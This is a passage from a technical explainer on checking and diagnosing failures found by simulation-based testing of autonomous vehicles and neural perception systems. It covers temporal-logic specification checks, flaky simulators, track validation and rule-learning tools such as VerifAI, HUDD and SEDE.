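- **Vacuity.** The program replaces one occurrence of a predicate with "false". If the original formula implies the altered one, that predicate had no effect.

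All three use a solver to check whether any trace satisfies some formula. To test whether $A$ implies $B$, for instance, the program checks whether any trace satisfies $A \wedge \neg B$. The solver has to account for how the predicates are related. In $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\big(v>100 \vee \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(v>80)\big)$, the first predicate has no effect because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A solver that treated the two predicates as unrelated would not detect this, so the program first splits the speeds into non-overlapping ranges.

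The redundancy check can catch a formula that would raise false alarms. One task in the team's user study required that at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed would go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. A participant wrote:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}(v>100)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(v>100)$$

The first half of the formula requires the speed to stay above 100 throughout, so a car that drops to 90 for three seconds violates the formula even though it meets the English requirement. The program correctly flags the second half as redundant, but the mistake is in the first half. The second half is the correct translation, and an engineer who deleted it would keep the false alarm.

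Of the study's 30 participants, 20 came from the academic community at Arizona State University and had little or no experience of working with requirements, and ten came from industry and had some. Each received ten automotive requirements in English and formalised them with a graphical tool. The team ran the checks on 87 of the resulting formulas. Five failed the validity check, nine of the remaining 82 failed the redundancy check, and five of the remaining 73 failed the vacuity check, for a total of 19 formulas, or 22%. The true error rate was probably higher, since a formula with the wrong threshold or deadline passes all three checks. Most checks were quick, but for two formulas the vacuity check took about 5 and 11 hours.

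### Runs that never tested the requirement

Even when a formula is correct, a trace can satisfy it trivially. The earlier braking requirement was that whenever the lead car brakes, the gap recovers to more than 10 m within 3 s. If the lead car never brakes, the run passes no matter what the following car does. Dokhanchi and colleagues call such a trace vacuous.

To detect one, their program works out the period in which the "if" part can affect the verdict and checks whether that part is false throughout. For the braking requirement, this means checking $\mathbf{G}_{[0,6]}\neg brake$. When temporal operators are nested, the program adds their intervals together. A condition inside an "always" from 4 to 6 s, which is itself inside an "always" from 1 to 2 s, matters from 5 to 8 s.

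One example is a standard model of an automatic transmission, which has no learned component. One requirement forbade the gearbox from shifting from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 simulated runs, the gearbox never shifted from second to first, so only 11 runs tested the requirement. Two of the other three requirements were tested in slightly fewer runs, 6 and 4 out of 2,000.

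The requirement with 1,996 vacuous runs also seems to contain the same mistake as the survey answer. The English version requires the speed to exceed 80 within 10 seconds "and from that point on" the engine speed to stay below 4,500. The printed formula replaces this "and" with an implication inside "eventually", so any car that starts from rest satisfies the formula at time 0.

Vacuous runs count as passes, so they don't raise false alarms, but they can mislead an engineer who later compares failing scenes with passing ones. For example, a foggy scene in which the lead car never braked is no evidence that the system copes with fog.

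### Was it the system or its input?

Ordinary STL does not distinguish the signals a system receives from those it produces, so a robustness value can measure how close the input came to not triggering the requirement, as in the earlier example of a request and a weak grant. In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues have the engineer declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and then compute two numbers. Output robustness is the margin on the output signals with the inputs held fixed. Input vacuity is the margin by which the inputs alone determine the verdict, and it is zero when they don't.

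Suppose the car-following requirement applies only when the cars start more than 5 m apart:

$$(start > 5)\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(gap > 2)$$

The starting distance is an input and the gap is an output. Three runs then give these values:

| Start (m) | Smallest gap (m) | Ordinary robustness | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
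| 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.5 | +∞ | +2.5 |

In the second run, the ordinary value is −0.2 because starting 0.2 m closer would have exempted the car. The output value shows that the car was 1 m too close. In the third run, the output robustness is infinite because the scene was outside the assumptions. Nothing the car did could have changed the verdict, and the run counts as a pass.

An input can also force a violation. If the engineer had joined the two parts with "and" instead of an implication, the third run would have an output robustness of −∞ and an input vacuity of −2.5. Ferrère and colleagues call this result "vacuously false". It is a reason to check the scene or the formula before the car.

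The distinction also affects which failures a search finds. On a model of an engine's fuel control, the team expressed the pedal angle in revolutions instead of degrees, which does not change the requirement. Ordinary robustness then stayed at 0.028 for all 100 iterations of the search, because the tiny pedal values determined the minimum. A search guided by output robustness found a violation after 88 iterations. On an industrial fuel-cell model, neither search found a violation, although output robustness helped a trace diagnosis point to the poor response rather than to a Boolean input. Neither model contains a learned component.

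All of this depends on the engineer writing down the assumption. The requirement $\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(gap > 2)$ alone doesn't account for braking distances, so the run that started 2.5 m apart is an ordinary failure with a finite output robustness, even if no car could have avoided it.

### Impossible and invalid scenes

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show whether a system is physically able to meet its specification. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ m to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears less than 27 m ahead, no software can keep the gap above 2 m by braking alone. The equivalent check for perception is to replace the classifier with a perfect one, as Dreossi and colleagues did with their braking system.

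It gets harder when nobody knows the assumptions. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, define a spurious failure as one that arises because the test input violates the system's environment assumptions. Their method learns candidate assumptions from many test results. For an aircraft autopilot that had to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds, it produced this rule:

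$$PitchWheel_{[0,300]} \le -28 \;\wedge\; Throttle_{[0,300]} \le 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{FAIL}$$

The autopilot fails if the nose points down and the throttle is nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. The team checked this against the handbook for the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver. According to the handbook, the pilot has to set the throttle high enough, and the aircraft can't climb with its nose down. Failures in that region therefore can't be used to judge how well the autopilot climbs.

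The program first uses half its budget on simulated tests, generating extra ones if passes or failures are scarce. It then trains surrogate models, which are fast statistical predictors of a test's result. If a surrogate's likely error is too small to change the predicted verdict, the program accepts the prediction and skips the simulation. Otherwise it runs the simulation and uses the result to improve the surrogates. Finally, a rule learner summarises the collected tests as conditions for failure.

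On 16 requirements, the learned rules classified 83% of random test inputs correctly. They caught 88% of the failures, but only 72% of the inputs they predicted would fail actually failed. An engineer who discarded every input predicted to fail would therefore also discard some passing tests.

The more serious difficulty is that an accurate rule doesn't show whether the failures it describes are spurious. The rule "Low sun and a braking lead car lead to failure" could be as accurate as the autopilot rule and describe a real weakness in the detector. To tell spurious failures from real ones, the team used the handbook for the autopilot and a domain expert for its other industrial case, a system that manages network traffic. Neither system contains a learned component. Doing the same for a neural detector requires a written description of the conditions in which it is meant to work.

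Jodat and colleagues point out that spurious failures can still be useful because they can show where a system needs a safeguard, for example against a pilot who engages the autopilot with the throttle closed.

### The same scene, run again

A simulated scene can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two degrees of it. If a scene $i$ gives the scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$ on $n$ runs, its soft flakiness is the spread:

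$$SF_i = \max\{f_1,\dots,f_n\} - \min\{f_1,\dots,f_n\}$$

A scene is hard flaky if some of its runs pass and others fail. If three runs of the car-following scene gave smallest gaps of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 m, its soft flakiness would be 0.9 m, and it would also be hard flaky because only the third run passes.

One study measured the flakiness of simulation tests on five setups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the setup, between 4% and 68% of the randomly generated tests showed notable variation in their scores, and between 1% and 74% were hard flaky. Four of the five setups had a hard-flaky rate above 6% on at least one measure. The rates vary so widely that one setup's rate is a poor guide to another's. The setup that tested only lane-keeping was the least flaky. Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules, had fewer flaky tests than Transfuser, which uses one network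 from sensors to commands.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found only 1% to 5% of its tests flaky and discarded those tests. According to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) observed in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

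Discarding flaky tests can discard real failures. In one of Amini and colleagues' examples, a car approaching a bicycle from behind avoids it on one run and hits it on another, and both runs look realistic. A car that sometimes hits a cyclist has a problem, whatever caused the runs to differ. In another example, a car drives normally on one run, but on a later run it veers off the road for no visible reason, crosses a car park and crashes into a building. That looks much more like a defect in the simulation. The flakiness score doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to watch the recordings.

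Some of the variation comes from the system under test. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied a simulated rover steered by a neural network. The sources of randomness they list include the physics engine, arithmetic rounding, event scheduling, variation in the neural network's computing time, and message delays between software components. A real rover also has the last two. They also found that removing unneeded parts of a failing test often made the failure more reproducible, apparently because those parts had added randomness of their own.

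Repeating a test helps, but a few reruns can still miss an intermittent failure. If a scene fails on 30% of runs and the runs are independent, five reruns will all pass with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Reruns also take a lot of computing time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. On three setups, the classifiers reached F1 scores, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 85%, 82% and 96%. These scores are high enough for the classifiers to be useful in deciding which scenes to rerun first.

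Another option is to repeat the test in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the intuition that a result is more reliable when two simulators agree on it. This should help with defects specific to one simulator, but not with an impossible scene, where the system will fail in both.

### Taking simulated failures to a test track

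The most important question is whether the failure would happen to a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. They built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in a simulator and simulated the car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The requirement was that the distance $dist$ from the centre of the car to the pedestrian stay above 2.5 metres at all times, written $\mathbf{G}(dist > 2.5)$.

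About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases violated the specification. The team then tested seven of the cases on a track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but had close neighbours that failed (M), and two had passed along with their close neighbours (S).

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance on each track run (m) | Violations |
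|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of failing cases violated the requirement again, and the car hit the dummy in one of them. Fourteen of the 15 runs of passing cases stayed safe. These results are encouraging for simulation, though they come from one junction, one car and 23 runs. A single track run can also be misleading. If the team had run F1 only once and got the 4.02 m result, they might have dismissed the failure as a simulator artefact, even though the car can hit a pedestrian in that scene.

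Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons the results differed. GPS error could shift the car's starting position, and a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulator's laser-sensor data were sparser than the real sensor's, its images were synthetic, and Apollo ran on different hardware. To separate these effects, the team simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings from the track. On a measure that counts both distance and time, the maximum difference between the simulated paths and the real one was 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and between the simulated paths themselves about 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between simulations had to come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

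The requirement was also imperfect because it measured distance from the car's centre, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre could be 30 cm from the bumper or nearly a metre and a half from the door, and both count as violations. The team judged that some of the violations on the track were not near-collisions.

Even when a failure carries over, its cause may be different. After replaying the logs, the team attributed the collision in F1 to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed the other F1 violation to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Both runs violated the specification in the same scene, but the suspected faults were in different modules.

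### An order for the checks

Repeatability is a tempting first test for a failure, but it is a bad one. A formula that no trace can satisfy fails every time, and so does an obstacle 10 m ahead of a car that needs 25 m to stop. An engineer who kept only the most repeatable failures would be favouring the spurious ones. The formula and the scene should therefore come before the reruns, which is convenient because they are usually cheaper to check:

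1. Run the validity, redundancy and vacuity checks on the formula. One result covers every counterexample from the same search.
2. Watch the failed run and ask whether the violation is something the requirement was meant to forbid. This is where a badly chosen distance measure shows up.
3. Check whether the inputs alone forced the verdict, and whether any system could have passed, using braking distances, a perfect substitute component or the operating handbook.
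4. Rerun the unchanged scene several times and record how often it fails.
5. For failures that would be expensive to repair or dangerous to ignore, try a second simulator or a track, again more than once.

The engineer needs the failure rate from the fourth step again when altering the scene to look for a cause. Suppose the original scene fails on 60% of runs, and the engineer removes the fog. One passing run is weak evidence that the fog mattered, because the original scene passes 40% of the time anyway. If removing the fog had no effect, four passes in a row would happen only about 2.6% of the time.

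## What conditions do the failing runs share?

After the checks, an engineer may still have a few hundred genuine counterexamples to the same specification, too many to debug one at a time. A rule such as "the car fails when the sun is low and the gap is short" would summarize them and suggest which images to collect and where to expect the next failure. Finding a reliable rule is difficult mostly because of how the search selected the scenes and which parameters it recorded.

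### A distribution over scenes

Any claim about what failing scenes have in common depends on which scenes were possible and how likely each one was. Scenic is a programming language for writing this down. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and each run of the program draws one. A program for the car-following case might look like this:

```
param time = (6*60, 18*60)
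ego = Car at 120 @ -570
lead = Car offset by (-0.5, 0.5) @ (10, 30),
    facing (-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require lead in ego.visibleRegion
```

Scenic draws a value uniformly from the range given by each pair of numbers in brackets. The first line sets the time of day, in minutes after midnight, to a value between 6:00 and 18:00. The second puts the car under test at fixed map coordinates. The lead car appears 10 to 30 m ahead, up to half a metre to either side, and within 5° of the direction of the road. The last line rejects any scene in which part of the lead car is out of view.

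Dreossi and colleagues wrote a short Scenic program to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit an autonomous car going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The program varied the starting positions, and the team added a simulated "smart intersection" that warned the autonomous car about the turning one. By sampling many variations, they could determine how early the warning had to come, which a single reconstruction wouldn't show.

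### Samplers and error tables

VerifAI, a toolkit from the same group, splits the falsification loop into interchangeable parts. A sampler draws each scene from a Scenic program or from ranges of values, and a monitor scores the trace the simulator returns. The monitor accepts a formula in metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL, or any Python function.

Passive samplers do not use the scores. They include uniform random sampling and Halton sequences, which spread the samples evenly over the ranges. Active samplers use earlier scores to choose the next scene. Cross-entropy sampling, for instance, gradually shifts probability towards the kinds of scene that scored worst. According to Dreossi and colleagues, passive samplers are suited to collecting diverse examples, while active ones efficiently produce similar counterexamples.

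VerifAI records the counterexamples in an error table, with one row per counterexample and one column per parameter. For parameters with a natural order, such as distance or brightness, it can run principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the failing scenes vary most. If a lower sun goes with a longer gap throughout the table, the first component will show that pattern. For parameters without an order, such as the type of car, VerifAI lists the values that recur most often. The results can steer the sampler or help choose images for retraining. VerifAI's tutorial gets these images by picking rows at random, picking the most similar rows, or generating new images from the principal components.

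Both analyses use only the failing scenes, which is a serious limitation for debugging. If 80% of the failing scenes are dry, but so are 80% of all scenes, the figure doesn't link dry conditions to failure. An engineer also needs VerifAI's table of passing scenes to find out what distinguishes failures from successes.

A row in the error table also gives little information about how the failure happened. For example, Dreossi and colleagues have published two accounts of the crash with the orange vehicle. The lane change begins too late in the preprint, but in the published version it begins too early and remains incomplete. The later account is presumably correct, though the parameters in the table are compatible with both.

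### From eight runs to a rule

Suppose a passive sampler has produced eight runs of the car-following scene:

| Run | Sun above horizon (°) | Rain | Starting gap (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | no | 28 | fail |
| 2 | 9 | no | 30 | pass |
| 3 | 13 | yes | 16 | fail |
| 4 | 17 | no | 21 | fail |
| 5 | 28 | yes | 19 | pass |
| 6 | 36 | no | 14 | pass |
| 7 | 45 | yes | 11 | fail |
| 8 | 60 | yes | 27 | pass |

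A decision tree is a standard way to turn such a table into a rule. The learning program tries every threshold on every parameter and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture for a group in which a share $p$ of the runs failed is

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when half of the runs failed and 0 when all the verdicts agree. The full table starts at 0.5. Splitting on rain leaves two failures and two passes on each side, so the value stays at 0.5. The best split on the gap reduces the average to about 0.43. Splitting on the sun at 22.5°, midway between runs 4 and 5, puts three failures and one pass on one side and the reverse on the other, for an average of 0.375. The program therefore chooses the sun:

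$$sun < 22.5^{\circ} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{FAIL}$$

Precision and recall measure how good the rule is. Precision is the share of covered runs that failed, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of all failed runs that the rule covers, also 3 of 4. Raising one usually lowers the other. The stricter rule "sun below 6.5°" has a precision of 100%, but it covers only run 1, so its recall is 25%.

Two more splits, both on the gap, would classify all eight runs correctly, but this is probably just memorisation, since one of the new branches would exist only to account for run 7. Even the first split is weak evidence that the sun has an effect. If it had none and four of the eight runs failed by chance, the four low-sun runs would include at least three failures about 24% of the time. The program also tried many other splits before choosing this one, which makes a chance match even more likely.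 Any such rule needs to be tested on runs that were not used to choose it.

### Rules for an object detector

*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in an image. The researchers wrote four Scenic programs for awkward traffic situations and rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. From each program, they generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them.

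Every image needed a verdict. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The team then computed an F1 score from the correct boxes ($TP$), the false boxes ($FP$) and the missed cars ($FN$), and the image passed if the score was above 0.8:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

This threshold affects which detector errors the rules describe. If an image contains one car, a single false box lowers the score to 0.67 and the image fails, but if it contains four, the detector can miss one and still pass with 0.86. In the scenario with four other cars, one cuts abruptly into the lane ahead, and an image in which the detector missed only that car would still count as a success.

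Kim and colleagues used decision trees and anchors to find rules. The anchor method starts from one image and searches for a few conditions on the scene that are enough, with high probability, to keep the verdict the same however the other features vary. This takes many queries, and rendering an image for each one would have been too slow, so they trained a random forest to predict the verdict from the scene features and queried that instead.

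They also tried both methods after dividing the passing and failing images into subgroups by the pattern of active neurons in an intermediate layer of the network. In all four scenarios, the most precise rule for correct detection came from a version that used these patterns. The failing images were less uniform, and the best failure pattern covered at most 27.6% of them. In three of the four scenarios, the best failure rule came from anchors without the patterns.

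Testing the failure rules was awkward, because their recall on the held-out images was very low and in some cases zero. The team therefore put each rule back into its Scenic program as an extra constraint and generated 500 new images from the narrower program. If the rule describes a region where the detector does badly, the failure rate should go up. These are the best results for each scenario:

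| Scenario | Failure rate, original program | Failure rate, with the rule | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car intrudes across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Other car within 8.84 m, of one particular model, and west of a given map coordinate |
| One car hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | Nearer car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" |
| Three cars merge, with the sun rising ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, a limit on the first car's heading and on how red the third car is |
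| A car cuts in while an oncoming car crosses the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular car models and three colour ranges |

Two rule-learning methods, each in two versions, produced 16 refined programs. Fourteen had a higher failure rate than the original, and two had a slightly lower one. Testing a rule on new images is a good check because those images can't have influenced the choice of rule. The first rule is a little surprising, since one might expect a detector to do better on a nearby car.

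However, the check measures only precision, so a rule can pass it and still account for hardly any of the failures. The fourth rule is the extreme case. Kim and colleagues write that features not mentioned in the Scenic program take uniformly random values, and there are 14 car models. If so, the chance that three cars are all of the required models is 1 in 2,744, and with the three colour ranges it falls to about 1 in 180,000. (The paper gives this rule's coverage of the feature space as 87%, which must measure something else.) The detector does fail more often in that tiny region, but repairing it there would barely change the overall failure rate.

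The rules also describe single images. None of these tests used the detector's output to control a car, so a high failure rate here does not necessarily mean that a car in the same scenes would violate its specification.

### Failures that come without parameters

So far each failing scene has come from a simulator, which provides a list of the scene's parameters, but a photograph from a real camera has no such list. An engineer can look through 500 misread photographs for something in common, but this is slow, and it's easy to miss a cause that affects only ten of them.

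HUDD, which Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed with the car-sensor supplier IEE, sorts the failing images into groups. It assumes that when a network misreads two images for the same reason, the same neurons will have contributed to both errors. To measure the contributions, HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the network's chosen answer and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to how much each contributed. For neuron $i$ in one layer and the neurons $l$ in the next, the relevance is

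$$R_i = \sum_{l} \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'l}}\, R_l$$

where $z_{il}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $l$. In an ordinary linear layer this is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of the connection, counting positive weights only. The relevance values for a whole layer make up a heatmap. HUDD then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap at every layer for every failing image, and scale the values in each layer to a common range.
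2. For each layer, measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.
3. Start with each image in a cluster of its own and keep merging clusters, choosing the merger that adds least to the variation within them.
4. Choose the number of clusters at the point where adding more barely tightens them.
5. Keep the layer whose clusters are tightest.

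Inner layers are useful here because they tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

One of IEE's networks classifies where a driver is looking, using eight directions such as "top left" and "middle right". The pupil was barely visible in two of this network's clusters, in one because of an unlikely face position and in the other because the eye was closed. In two more, the gaze direction was close to the border between two classes. In another, the eye was looking straight ahead, which was not one of the eight options, so every possible answer was wrong. More training images may help with the borderline cases, but the straight-ahead case requires adding a class.

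Clustering also makes rare problems easier to see. The simulator for this network produced few images with the head turned as far as it would go, so a network could fail on most of them and still have a high average accuracy. If those failures form their own cluster, an engineer will see them even if there are few. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains how to use the clusters in safety analysis. Each cluster represents a situation in which the network is likely to fail, and engineers estimate how often it will occur and how dangerous it would be, and decide what to do about it.

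HUDD also uses the clusters to choose images for retraining. It takes a pool of unlabelled images, finds the nearest failing image to each, and assigns the image to that cluster, up to a quota. The quota for cluster $C_i$ is

$$U_i = |Test| \cdot s \cdot (1 - accuracy) \cdot \frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

where $|Test|$ is the size of the test set, $s$ is a factor set by the labelling budget (0.3 in the experiments) and $|C|$ is the total number of failing images. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 80% and a cluster that holds 50 of the 200 failures, the quota is $1000 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 15$ images. The quota is necessary because every image in the pool has a nearest cluster, including all the images that the network reads correctly. After people have labelled the selected images, HUDD duplicates those from small clusters until all the clusters are the same size, so that retraining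 doesn't neglect the rare problems. In tests on six networks, accuracy rose by up to 30.24 percentage points.

The engineer still has to notice what the pictures in a cluster share, which may be something subtle, such as a turned head combined with light from a particular angle.

### From a cluster to a rule

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, which builds on HUDD and is meant to describe the shared property in words. SEDE searches for simulated images that affect the network in the same way as the real images in a cluster. Each simulated image comes with its parameters, so a program can learn a rule from those parameters.

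SEDE runs three evolutionary searches for each cluster. In the first, it looks for varied simulated images that belong to the cluster. It measures the distance $d$ from a simulated image's heatmap to that of the cluster's most central image, and divides it by the cluster's radius, so that $d \le 1$ means the image belongs. The search then minimises

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} similarity(i) & \text{if } d(i) \le 1\\ d(i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

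where the similarity, which is never above 1, compares the image's simulator parameters with those of its nearest neighbour in the current set. Images outside the cluster improve by moving closer to it, and those already inside improve by becoming less like one another. The variety is important because an evolutionary search can get stuck. It might produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45°, and a rule learned from these images would mention eye colour even if it has no effect on the network.

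In the second search, SEDE looks near each of these images for one that belongs to the cluster and that the network gets wrong. In the third, it takes each failing image and looks for the closest one that the network gets right. These pairs help the learning program find the border between failure and success.

An algorithm called PART then learns an ordered list of rules from the simulator's parameters. The paper gives an example for images of a driver's head:

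1. If the head is turned more than 50.34°, the network is wrong.
2. Otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34°, the network is right.
3. Otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°, the network is wrong.
4. Otherwise, if it is tilted 60° or less, the network is right.
5. Otherwise, the network is wrong.

The rules apply in order, so the third covers only heads that the first two do not, namely those turned between 30° and 50.34°.

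Pairing failing images with similar passing ones can keep a shared condition out of the rules. If everyone in a failing cluster is looking upwards, people in the similar passing images probably are too. Upward gaze then doesn't separate the two groups, so PART leaves it out, even though it may contribute to the failures. SEDE therefore adds the range of values that each parameter missing from the rules takes in the failing images.

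Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks. Two of them classify the pose of the head, one trained with a simple simulator and one with a more detailed one. The third finds landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. HUDD had produced 31 clusters, and SEDE obtained rules for 26 of them. To check the rules, the team generated 500 new simulated images that matched each one. For 25 of the 26, the network's accuracy was significantly lower than on random simulated images. They then retrained each network on 50 images per cluster and tested it on real photographs:

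| | Head pose, simple simulator | Head pose, detailed simulator | Face landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on images that match a rule | 6.2–79.8% | 34.0–66.6% | 2.0–39.2% |
| Accuracy on real photographs, before retraining | 51.65% | 51.03% | 80.06% |
| After retraining with SEDE | 56.15% | 69.68% | 86.14% |
| After retraining with HUDD | 45.80% | 60.65% | 79.94% |
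| After retraining with random images | 44.33% | 55.57% | 77.41% |

HUDD made two of the networks slightly or clearly worse in this experiment, in contrast to its earlier results. The team explains that HUDD can only select images from an existing pool. The pool consisted of random simulated faces, and the simple simulator rarely produced the kind of image that causes failures, whereas SEDE can generate such images itself.

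The evidence is strong that the rules describe bad regions in the simulator, but weaker that they explain failures on real photographs. The team formed the clusters from the same real photographs it later used to measure the improvement. For each method, it also retrained three times and kept the network that did best on those photographs. Keeping the best network favours all three methods alike, but reusing the photographs favours SEDE and HUDD over the random images. The photographs for testing head pose also showed only one person, and those for training showed only one other, so some of the rules may describe how the network misreads the test person's face. The searches are also slow, averaging 200, 100 and 100 hours for the more detailed simulator, which takes 100 seconds to make one image.

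### Conditions that a program can prove

EPIcuRus is a tool for controllers modelled in the block-diagram language Simulink. It looks for assumptions, which are conditions on the inputs under which a component *always* meets its requirement, rather than for conditions that failing runs share.

The first steps are familiar. EPIcuRus generates tests, runs them and trains a decision tree on the verdicts. A branch of the tree that ends in passes becomes a candidate assumption. For the eight runs in the table, the candidate would be "the sun is at least 22.5° above the horizon". The tool then passes the candidate to a model checker, a program that reasons about all possible behaviours of a model instead of sampling them. If $M$ is the model, $A$ the assumption and $\varphi$ the requirement, the model checker looks for a behaviour that satisfies

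$$M \wedge A \wedge \neg\varphi$$

If none exists, the assumption is proven. If one does, the assumption is too weak, so the tool generates more tests, concentrating on values near the thresholds of the most influential inputs, and learns again. The candidate from the table would be rejected because run 7 failed with the sun at 45°. The next tree might add that the gap must be at least 12.5 m.

The aim is to find the least restrictive assumption that the model checker will accept, because a provable assumption can still be too restrictive to be useful. An assumption that no input satisfies is trivially provable, and one that allows only clear noon skies and 30 m gaps may be provable but of little help.

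An assumption also gives a failure condition indirectly, since every failure must lie outside it. But the scenes outside it may include many that pass.

This approach depends on a model that a model checker can analyse, which rules out most large perception networks. If a system contains one, an engineer can only test a sample of scenes. If 300 independent scenes drawn at random from the supposedly safe region all pass, this is good evidence that the failure rate there is below about 1%, because at a 1% failure rate all 300 would pass only 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). But a car that meets such scenes millions of times could still fail tens of thousands of times at a rate near 1%.

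### How the search distorts the rule

Falsification is designed to find failures, so it produces far more of them than ordinary driving does. A rule's precision depends heavily on this. Suppose a rule covers a share $r$ of failing runs and a share $s$ of passing runs, and that a share $f$ of all runs fail. Then

$$precision = \frac{r f}{r f + s(1-f)}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, the rule's precision is 90% if half of the runs in the falsifier's tables are failures. If one run in 1,000 fails in ordinary driving, the precision of the same rule is about 0.9%. The rule would still be useful, since a scene it covers is about nine times as likely to fail as an average one. But an engineer who read "90%" as the chance that the car will fail in low sun would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 100.

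Recall is also unreliable, because an active sampler finds some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose that in ordinary driving, half of failures involve low sun and half involve heavy rain. A search that finds a low-sun failure first will keep returning to similar scenes because they score badly, and it might end up with 170 low-sun failures and 30 heavy-rain failures. A rule about low sun would then appear to account for 85% of failures when the true figure is 50%. A third type of failure, in a part of the space the sampler never visited, would not appear.

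The easiest remedy is to use an active sampler to find the failures and suggest a rule, then a passive sampler to draw fresh scenes and measure how well the rule does. Kim and colleagues did their check this way, drawing the 500 new images from the Scenic program itself. Sampling again from the original program would also give the rule's recall, though this takes a great many runs if failures are rare.

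Even a passive sample is only as realistic as the distribution it is drawn from. Every Scenic program in that study used uniform distributions, and the game has 14 kinds of weather, so by default a blizzard was as likely as a clear sky. The study's failure rates reflect that unrealistic mix of weather. To estimate how often a detector will fail on real roads, one would need realistic probabilities for the weather, the traffic and the time of day.

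### Stand-ins and missing features

A rule can use the wrong parameter when two parameters vary together. In the traffic-island scenario, the best rule for *correct* detection was that the other car's $x$ coordinate on the game's map should be at least −198.1. Kim and colleagues point out that, for the camera's fixed position, this condition was equivalent to the other car being more than 11 m away. Distance could plausibly explain the result, but a map coordinate doesn't itself make a car easier to see. If the camera moved to another street, the coordinate rule would be meaningless, though a distance rule might still hold.

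The engineer can't tell from that scenario's images whether the coordinate or the distance matters. More images from the same program wouldn't help, because the two would still vary together. The engineer has to generate scenes in which they vary independently, for instance by moving the camera. Simulators are well suited to this. On a real road, a low sun always brings long shadows, but a simulator may let the engineer switch the shadows off.

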